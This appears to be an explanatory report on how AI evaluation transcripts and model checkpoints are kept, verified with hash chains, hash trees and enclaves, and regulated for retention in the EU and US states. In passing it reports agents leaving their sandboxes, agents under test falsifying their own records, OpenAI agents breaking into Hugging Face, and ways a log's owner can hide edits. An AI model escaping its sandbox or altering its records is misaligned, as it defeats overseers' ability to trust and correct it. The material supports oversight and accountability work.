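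To isolate the effect of the new harness, METR compared five models on the original tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. Because it had scores for each task, it could run paired tests like the one above. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, which looks like a bigger change than o3's fall from 94 to 78, but METR did not report a significant difference in Sonnet's scores. Without the item-level results, METR might well have attributed Sonnet's change to the harness instead of o3's.

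The March 2026 correction, by contrast, fixed a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on steep curves, called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). For the strongest models, which can do most of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their estimated horizons were too long. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The runs themselves were sound, so METR could recompute the estimates from stored outcomes and task lengths, even for models that nobody can run any more.

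METR also used the same stored results to test other reasonable analysis choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it removed the model's excellent results on a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR also changed the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

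The human baseline is a larger source of doubt. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and better statistics can't make up for the missing measurements. A rough adjustment for noise in the task lengths lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against relying on the exact figure.

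METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat these calculations or try their own. It also shows the original and current series side by side. Readers can see how much of a difference in results comes from the method, though people still disagree about individual results, as they did over GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

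### Keeping old models runnable

A checkpoint that still runs is itself a baseline, because researchers can use it to investigate questions that evaluators did not ask at the time, which stored results do not allow. If researchers develop a better test for deception in 2028, they can check whether today's models also fail it. A runnable checkpoint also allows resampling, in which investigators restart the model from a chosen point in a stored transcript to see what else it might have done.

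In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it later deploys for significant internal use. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models and, more speculatively, the models' possible welfare. It describes keeping the weights as a small, low-cost step. Keeping models available to the public costs more, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves.

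The commitment therefore preserves the baseline without giving outsiders access to it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail, and the company acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. It retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026 and Opus 4 in June, and plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. After that, METR will not be able to rerun any of the three Claude models in the table above through Anthropic's public service. If METR changes its tasks again, it will have to get special access or reuse the old figures.

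One exception is Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use it after its retirement, and researchers can request API access. Anthropic does not promise the same for other models.

The commitment also leaves out much of what evaluators test, including partly trained checkpoints, helpful-only versions, and models that Anthropic neither released nor used much internally. Anthropic may keep these anyway, but the results that most need rechecking after an incident could come from one of them. It would be sensible to extend the commitment to every checkpoint whose results appear in a system card, at least until the retention period for the corresponding logs ends.

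A model's weights alone may not be enough to reproduce an old result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends also preserving the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the software and hardware environment, the decoding settings and the exact set of requests. With all of these, an evaluator can repeat the test under the same conditions, though the output may still vary. For a frontier model, the archive should also include the system prompt and filters used during the test.

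Evaluators can partly protect their baselines by including an open-weight model in every test. Anyone can keep a copy, so no company can withdraw it. If its score changes between two rounds, the evaluator knows that something in the tasks or harness has changed. But an open model won't show how a retired frontier model would have done on a new task. Someone still has to run the old checkpoint to find that out.

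## Proving that a log has not been altered

A developer that keeps its logs and baselines can also edit them, and an outsider who receives a transcript years later has no obvious way to tell. Cryptography offers a partial solution that takes little effort. When it runs the tests, the developer publishes a short code computed from the records, and anyone can later check a disclosed record against that code.

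### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is one word or a 2 MB transcript. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If someone deletes "not" from the web-shop agent's remark that the archive was probably not the intended way in, the transcript's hash changes completely. Anyone who kept the original hash can recompute it from the altered transcript and see that the two don't match, but they can't tell from the hashes what changed.

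A separate hash for each log entry doesn't help if someone deletes an entry along with its hash. The remedy is to link the entries, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of agents' tool use that works this way:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, the number n, the content of entry n)

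If someone deletes entry 212, the numbering jumps from 211 to 213, and entry 213 contains a hash that doesn't match entry 211. A checking program recomputes the chain of hashes from the start and reports the first break.

Somebody with full control of a hash-chained log can remove an entry and hide the gap by renumbering the later entries and recomputing their hashes. They can also cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter chain with no break in it. Either way, the chain's last hash changes, so an outsider who kept the old one can tell that the log was altered. If no outsider has the old hash, the chain gives no protection against the log's owner.

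### Committing to a million transcripts

With a hash tree, a developer that has 1,048,576 transcripts of 2 MB each, about 2.1 TB in all, needs to publish only a single 32-byte value. A list of individual hashes would take up 33.6 MB. If the developer hashed the whole archive as one file, anyone checking one transcript would need all of them.

With eight transcripts, the developer hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new values, then two, then one. This last value is the root. To prove that transcript 3 was in the tree, the developer discloses the transcript and three hashes: H4, H12 (from the pair 1 and 2) and H5678 (from the other half of the tree). The person checking it computes

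H3 = hash(transcript 3)
H34 = hash(H3, H4)
H1234 = hash(H12, H34)
root = hash(H1234, H5678)

and compares the result with the published root. A changed transcript would give a different H3 and therefore a different root.

Each level of the tree halves the number of values, so the proof needs one hash per level. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the tree has 20 levels, and the proof takes

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

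Doubling the number of transcripts in a hash tree would add only 32 bytes to the proof that a given transcript is in the log. Hash trees already work at a much larger scale than AI evaluations need. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, uses them to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

A developer could use a hash tree to commit to its logs before a release. Suppose it finishes testing a model in March 2027. It publishes the root in the system card and gets a timestamp from an outside service, which signs the root together with the time. The root reveals nothing about the tasks or the answers, so publishing it can't contaminate the test or leak dangerous material. In 2030, a court asks whether the model left its sandbox during testing. The developer discloses transcript 412,306 and its 20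 hashes, and the court's expert uses them to recompute the root. If the result matches the published root, the transcript existed in this form before the release.

The developer has to keep the exact file, because even converting it to a new log format changes the hash. If a researcher later corrects a score, the correction belongs in a new entry, with the original left unchanged. Short records need a random value mixed in before hashing. Otherwise, if a record is only "pass" or "fail", for example, an outsider could hash both words and see which one matches.

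Redaction also needs planning, because removing one name from a transcript changes its hash. The developer can hash each message separately and build the transcript's hash from those hashes. It can then disclose some messages and give only the hashes of the others. *aiAuthZ* describes a similar method for deletion. Its log chains hashes of the sensitive content, so the operator can erase the content and still show that the rest of the log is intact.

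The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose which transcripts to disclose, because it could pick flattering ones. After the developer has published the root, an auditor could request transcripts from random positions in the tree. If the developer has lost or refuses to produce 1% of the transcripts, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The auditor can review the sample under a confidentiality agreement, so the transcripts don't have to become public.

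Outside evaluators can use the same method. A developer that has given a non-logging guarantee may worry that the evaluator could change the log during a dispute. If the evaluator gives the developer the root on the day of the test, the developer learns nothing about the tasks but can detect later changes.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed since someone hashed it, but the record may have been false already. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's integrity check.

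Records can also be wrong without tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked language models and people to find the altered copies. The model that best distinguished altered copies from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

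A second record outside the harness's control did work. The researchers routed all traffic between harness and model through a logging program, and separately recorded which processes ran and which files changed. They then checked this ledger for events missing from the harness's log, and checked the log for entries that the ledger didn't support, which had been invented or rewritten. On runs with GPT-5.5, using comparison rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Fixing the rules mattered because in an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions named beforehand, and the researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after they had seen the records.

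These runs lasted seven minutes at most, so the method still needs testing on runs that last for days. But in any evaluation, the recorder should run on a machine the agent can't reach and under an account it can't use, especially since agents under test have falsified parts of their own records.

The experiment also assumed that whoever operates the test is honest, which people may doubt in a dispute with a developer. Dai and colleagues checked their own ledger against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every byte matched. A frontier developer testing its own model can't offer the same reassurance, because it is also the provider. As the tests run, it would have to send a copy of the log, or at least the root, to another party such as a government institute, an outside evaluator or a cloud company. A full copy is better because it also protects against loss, but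 the recipient then has sensitive material to guard.

Proving that a log is complete is harder than proving that it has not been altered. One recording system, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), explicitly leaves proof of completeness out of its design goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a log can't establish its own completeness. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs them. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on the claim "a person approved every email", which is true in the first case and false in the second. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they cover only what the agent logged. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs an independent record that would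 show any missing email, such as the mail server's.

Numbering runs can help show that a developer has disclosed all of them, if a service outside the test team issues each number before the run starts. A discarded run then leaves a gap in the sequence. The team could still start a run without asking for a number. To catch that, an auditor could compare the numbered runs with the usage records of the servers that ran the model.

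A complete, unaltered log of one test can still mislead if the developer ran several tests and chose the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a case in which a frontier lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. Filing a plan before testing makes this kind of selection harder. The plan should specify the checkpoint, tasks, number of attempts, token budget and grading rules. If it specifies 40 tasks with ten attempts each, the log must contain 400 transcripts, including those of crashed runs, and the developer has to explain any that are missing. A developer that wants to keep the plan secret can publish its hash instead.

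Zhao recommends deciding in advance who will write the records and how they will be used to settle a claim. An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. The last finding is the right one when a log is missing, since losing the record of an approval doesn't show that nobody gave it. A developer could still rehearse the test privately before filing the plan, and only independent records of the model's use would reveal that.

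### Verifying a score without seeing the model or the test

Anyone checking a score against transcripts has to see the transcripts, and anyone repeating the test needs access to both the model and the tasks. Researchers have tried to avoid the need for such access by using secure hardware and cryptographic proofs.

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software inside the enclave, a step called attestation. The developer and the evaluator check that this hash matches the program they agreed on, then send in the encrypted weights and test questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

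Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version that also signs a statement tying the score to the hashes of the model, test code and questions. They ran three standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs language models, so it generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. An ordinary processor with the same number of cores cost $2.61, so most of the 48-fold difference comes from the lack of a GPU. They also had to compress the model, which then scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU with a longer context. An attested score is therefore valid only for the exact version in the enclave.

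A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it can keep some of the inputs secret. A developer could use one to prove that a model whose weights have a particular hash produced a particular answer, without disclosing the weights. Creating a proof is very slow. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step, which produces one token, of a language model with 250,000 parameters. Proving a 500-token answer one step at a time would take 16 days, although many computers could share the work. The key file needed to create the proofs was 219 GB. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

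The Llama model in the enclave was 32,000 times larger than this one, and South and colleagues considered their system too slow for frontier models. The figures for proofs date from early 2024, and research has continued since. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats verifiable testing as one of the field's three main tasks.

Google DeepMind is known to have used an enclave to test one of its own proprietary models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August 2026. The non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unpublished safety prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on the institute's own private prompts about harmful content. Anthropic had taken part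 in an earlier trial with staff from Britain's AISI, but that trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds of the earlier trial's 28 minutes, and that people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The Google pilot used an Nvidia H100, a GPU with enclave support, which should avoid most of the slowdown that Schnabl and colleagues measured. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia rather than measuring it. They published no scores. The pilot shows that the procedure can work for a fixed set of prompts on a single GPU. Larger models need many linked GPUs, and an agent test like the web shop would also need tools and virtual machines.

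The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's protection also depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding, and here the cloud company belonged to the same group as the model's developer. An independent cloud company and attestation service would strengthen the evidence.

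According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. The evaluator therefore holds the only copy of both, as it would under a non-logging guarantee.

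## How long records must be kept

A published hash can be used to check a file only while someone still has the file. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have set minimum periods for keeping records about frontier models, mostly five or ten years. These periods apply to documents about the tests, such as descriptions, reports and the unredacted versions of published papers. The rules in the EU, California and New York don't expressly require a developer to keep its transcripts.

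### Ten years in the EU

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act require documentation from providers of general-purpose AI models, but neither article sets a retention period. Article 53 requires providers to draw up technical documentation. Article 55 adds duties for providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate their models, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents.

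Article 54 of the EU AI Act indirectly sets a retention period for evaluation records. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The representative must show it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. For a systemic-risk model, the documentation includes a description of the evaluations and their results.

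Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial website that reproduces the final text. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

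Measure 10.1 of that chapter requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, its safeguards, how it fits into larger systems, and the evaluations, "including their results and strategies". They must keep this description for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of their main risk decisions and the reasons for them, but it is unclear whether the ten-year minimum applies to those records.

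Under the Transparency chapter, a developer that updates its model documentation must also keep the earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. If it corrects a figure, the AI Office should still be able to see the original. Signatories also promise to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". This is weaker than publishing a hash, because it gives outsiders no way to check for deliberate changes.

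Measure 9.4 sets a separate period for incident records, requiring signatories to keep the relevant information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date of the documentation, whichever is later.

The AI Office can demand documents from any provider, whether or not it signed the Code. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

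The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and people often confuse those rules with the periods above. Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as the provider controls them, for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. These logs record the system at work on real cases, so the six-month rule doesn't cover a frontier developer's pre-release tests. Article 18 requires ten years for the technical documentation of high-risk systems, the same length as in the Code, which adds to the confusion.

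The two sets of rules connect at one point. A national authority investigating a high-risk system built on another company's general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to obtain the model's documentation.

### Five years in the American states

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA archive of AI laws, places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model they release, summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and "retain the unredacted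 information for five years".

What the developer must keep therefore depends on what it chose to write. If it describes the web-shop test in a published report and blacks out a sentence about the forgotten backup archive, it must keep that sentence for five years. If it writes only that the model found the flag in seven of ten runs, it has nothing to redact, and SB 53 doesn't prohibit it from deleting all ten transcripts the next day.

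New York came close to adopting a much stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 separately required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

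An amendment removed that duty. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the governor signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole original article with one that closely follows SB 53. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to keep only the unredacted versions of what they publish, for five years.

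The amendment also weakened enforcement. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original penalties applied to violations of any duty, including the one on test records. Under the amended version, the attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Failing to keep unredacted information is not among the listed violations.

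Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives officials an express right to demand the unredacted versions. The original New York bill gave the attorney general a right to see almost all of a developer's safety protocol, but no similar right to the test records. State officials therefore have to rely on their general powers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Fifteen states had already told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

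Illinois's SB 315 also has the five-year rule for redacted information, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but adds independent audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's framework requirements. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy.

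An audit report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so it might record that the auditor read 300 transcripts but include none of them. If the developer later deleted the transcripts, the auditor's notes could be the best surviving evidence, so a rule requiring auditors to keep their records would be valuable. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025 that concerns auditors of AI systems, would be a natural place for one.

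| Rule | Who must keep records | Which records | How long | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | EU representatives of developers based outside the EU | Technical documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Descriptions of evaluations, with results, and of the model and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office, on request |
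| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Information gathered about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities receive incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | No express right to demand them |
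| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | No express right to demand them |
| Illinois SB 315, redactions | Frontier developers | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | The public sees the redacted version |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | Large frontier developers | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus 5 years | State agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy |

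Retention periods for a single model can differ by several years. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 and retires it a year later. The developer must keep the EU documentation until March 2037. New York's original rule would have required it to keep the test records until March 2033. Under the amended act, it can discard the unredacted versions of the release documents in March 2032 if the five years run from publication, which the text doesn't specify.

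### Models that developers test but never release

The EU's ten-year periods begin when a model goes on the market, so they never begin for a model that the developer doesn't release. Some of the most worrying records concern unreleased models. OpenAI said that the main driver of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it had never put on the market. The Next Web points out that the Act's incident-reporting and security duties may not apply to such a model.

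The gap is narrower than it seems because many of the models developers test are unreleased versions of models they later sell. The Code's glossary generally defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions and those same versions with few or no safeguards. The evaluation of a helpful-only version therefore belongs in the released model's documentation.

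Partly trained checkpoints probably belong there too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and includes anything the developer later makes from that run. If OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a model it sells in Europe, the company would struggle to argue that the two were separate. If the research model had its own pre-training run, the ten-year rule would have no starting date.

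The five-year rule for incidents avoids this problem because the five years start at the incident or the documentation. But a developer could still argue that an incident involving a model it never marketed falls outside the Act, and therefore outside a Code meant to show compliance with the Act.

California's and New York's laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an unreleased model can qualify. Large developers must send a state office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents, even if the model was never released. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, though. If an agent broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone, the break-in would probably count only if the agent had also used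 deception to get around its developer's controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk by doing so.

These rules don't require the developer to keep the underlying logs. The five-year duty applies to documents that a developer publishes with redactions, so it doesn't cover the summaries of internal use, which go confidentially to the state. A developer has to publish a report only when it "deploys" a model, and neither law counts giving a model to outsiders primarily for evaluation as deployment. A developer could therefore test a model for six months, give METR access to evaluate it, abandon the model and delete the records without breaking either law's retention rule.

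New York's original bill would have covered more of these cases. It defined deployment to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. If staff used an unreleased model to answer their email, for example, the duty to keep its test records could have applied. The amended definition covers only models the developer makes available to a third party.

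### Whether "test results" include transcripts

A developer can describe an evaluation and its results in detail without keeping a transcript. For the web-shop task, Measure 10.1 would require something like a description of the server, the scaffold, the token limit and the ten attempts, seven of which passed. If nobody had read the transcripts before the developer deleted them, the description would omit the backup archive, and a reader in 2035 could not find out about it.

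New York's original rule wouldn't have solved this. To let others replicate the procedure, a developer would need to keep the task code, settings, scaffold and grading rules, along with the results. An outsider could then repeat the test if the model still ran, but the new runs might go differently. Even if they showed that the model can leave its sandbox, they couldn't establish whether it did so on a particular day or whose computer it reached.

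Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the report that a signatory gives the AI Office at a model's release must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, so a developer can't omit an important run it knows about just because random sampling missed it.

Five samples are unlikely to reveal something that the developer overlooked. In an evaluation with 400 runs, suppose the agent left its sandbox in four. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one of the four is

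1 − (396/400 × 395/399 × 394/398 × 393/397 × 392/396) ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

With 100 transcripts, the chance rises to about 69%. The AI Office may ask for more samples later, and the signatory must then provide "a sufficiently large number". This is the best legal argument for keeping transcripts, because a developer that deleted them after filing its report couldn't comply. Running the evaluation again would produce samples from a different set of runs. At present, a company could say that it met every express time limit and still have no transcripts to send, so the Code should state the duty to keep them explicitly and specify how long it lasts.

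Once somebody notices an incident, signatories must analyse its cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, and keep the relevant information they gather for five years. This requirement should protect the transcript of a known break-in, but it doesn't cover the transcript of a break-in nobody has noticed, which looks like any other old test record.

### What developers promise voluntarily

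Developers could fill these gaps in the frameworks that California and New York require them to publish, but neither law requires them to do so. Each law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, outside assessments, cybersecurity and incident response, but neither list includes how long the developer keeps its evaluation records.

METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, includes a section on record-keeping, and its summary commits the developer to keeping detailed records throughout the model's lifecycle. The lifecycle starts with pre-training, which is a better point to begin keeping records than release. However, the template is only an example for a hypothetical company. METR explicitly declines to present it as an ideal framework, and developers are bound only if they adopt similar language.

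Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models, but this promise doesn't cover the records of their tests. In 2040, the company should still be able to run Claude Opus 4.5, though people may not be able to read what it did in its 2025 tests.

The main American guidance, the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not set a number of years either. This voluntary framework asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and the tools they used, but lets each organisation decide how long to keep the records.

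A voluntary promise to keep records can become legally enforceable. New York's attorney general may seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework, so a company whose framework said "we keep all evaluation transcripts for five years" would have to do that or change the framework. If the change was material, the company would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and outsiders would at least learn that it had decided to keep less.

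### Reasons to delete, and how strong they are

Cost is the weakest reason to delete transcripts. A million transcripts of 2 MB each take up 2 TB. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for ordinary cloud storage, keeping them costs

2,000 GB × $0.02 × 120 months = $4,800 for ten years.

Backups and security would multiply this figure several times without making it significant for a frontier developer. Snapshots of the agent's environment, however, would take up 1,000 TB for 400 runs at 2.5 TB each, and storing them would cost $2.4 million over the same period. Cost is a good reason to keep only selected snapshots, but it does not justify deleting the text.

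Privacy is a more serious concern because agents sometimes leave their test environments. Ordinary evaluation logs contain little about private individuals, but an agent that reaches a real system may copy whatever it finds into its transcript. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. A developer could therefore hold other people's data for a decade without their knowledge. European data-protection law generally forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and the Code's five-year period for incidents is subject to other EU law.

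A developer that has to remove sensitive data rarely needs to delete the whole record. It can remove a customer list or a private file and keep the command that fetched it, the time, the size and a hash of the removed content, so investigators can still see what the agent did. Passwords and access keys become much less sensitive once their owners have replaced them, which they need to do after a break-in. The data's owners should have a say in when the developer removes it, because they may need the full copy to establish what they lost.

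Thieves would also want the archive because transcripts of helpful-only models may contain instructions for weapons or details of unfixed software flaws. The developer already has to guard the model's weights, from which a thief could generate similar material, but the transcripts add to the risk. They are much smaller than a frontier model's weights, so they are easier to smuggle out, and a thief who has them doesn't need to search for the useful answers. Developers should encrypt the most dangerous transcripts, store them offline and limit access to a few named people. For a small number of biological or chemical transcripts, it may be better to delete the harmful passages, provided someone independent first reads them and records what they contained.

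Legal exposure is probably the reason for limiting retention that company lawyers care about most, although few developers would say so publicly. A transcript of a model doing something dangerous in March is strong evidence for someone harmed by the same behaviour in October. Employees may also write less frankly if they expect a hostile lawyer to read their comments. A strict duty to keep everything recorded could also tempt a developer to record less.

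A company may normally delete old records under a routine policy, but it must preserve relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit. Even before then, deleting records can hurt an honest developer. Under both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a false statement about catastrophic risk isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The natural way to prove this is with the test records behind the statement, and a developer that has deleted them must rely on its own word in court.

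For the public, the legal risk that records pose to a company is a reason to have a retention rule. The records most likely to damage a company are often the ones a victim or regulator most needs, so the company shouldn't be free to choose how long to keep them. Because companies may be tempted to record less, the rule should also specify what a log must contain.

### Comparing the periods with a real delay

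The right retention period depends on how long problems can go unnoticed. One incident from January 2026 came to light only in August, about seven months later. If the developer had deleted its evaluation logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, the transcript of the incident would have been gone by 31 July.

Five or ten years would have been long enough, but the laws apply those periods to summaries and descriptions, which couldn't have mentioned an incident that nobody had noticed. Under the American laws and the Code's express time limits, the developer could have deleted the transcript in February.

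One case can't show the typical delay, and the longest is probably more than seven months. An incident from 2026 that takes three years to find can't be among the known cases yet. Developers also find old incidents only where the logs still exist, so short retention makes delays look shorter than they are.

It would be reasonable to keep all transcripts for at least five years from the date of the test, whether or not the developer releases the model. The Code sets the same period for known incidents, and the extra storage costs very little. Counting from the test also works for unreleased models, which have no release date to count from. New York's new AI office will be able to make rules implementing the RAISE Act and consider further reporting and publication requirements, but the act does not expressly authorize it to require developers to keep transcripts. The legislature would probably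 have to restore that duty.

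## How outside evaluators get access to unpublished logs

A developer can keep its transcripts for five years without showing them to anyone. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but an outside evaluator such as METR has no similar right and sees only what the developer agrees to show. The evaluator's agreement with the developer also determines how much the evaluator may tell the public.

### Four levels of access

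Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent ever left its sandbox during the 400 runs of the evaluation that included the web shop. The evaluator's level of access determines how much they can establish.

In the most limited form of access, the evaluator sends questions and the developer answers them. METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions when testing GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Evaluators can often run the model too. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received answers to a questionnaire and had access through OpenAI's API to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought.

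If the web-shop developer answers that no agent left its sandbox, an evaluator with this access can rerun the tasks to see whether the model tries to escape, but can't establish what happened in the original 400 runs. Even an honest developer could be wrong, because it's possible that nobody checked. A written answer still has some value because it puts the company on record.

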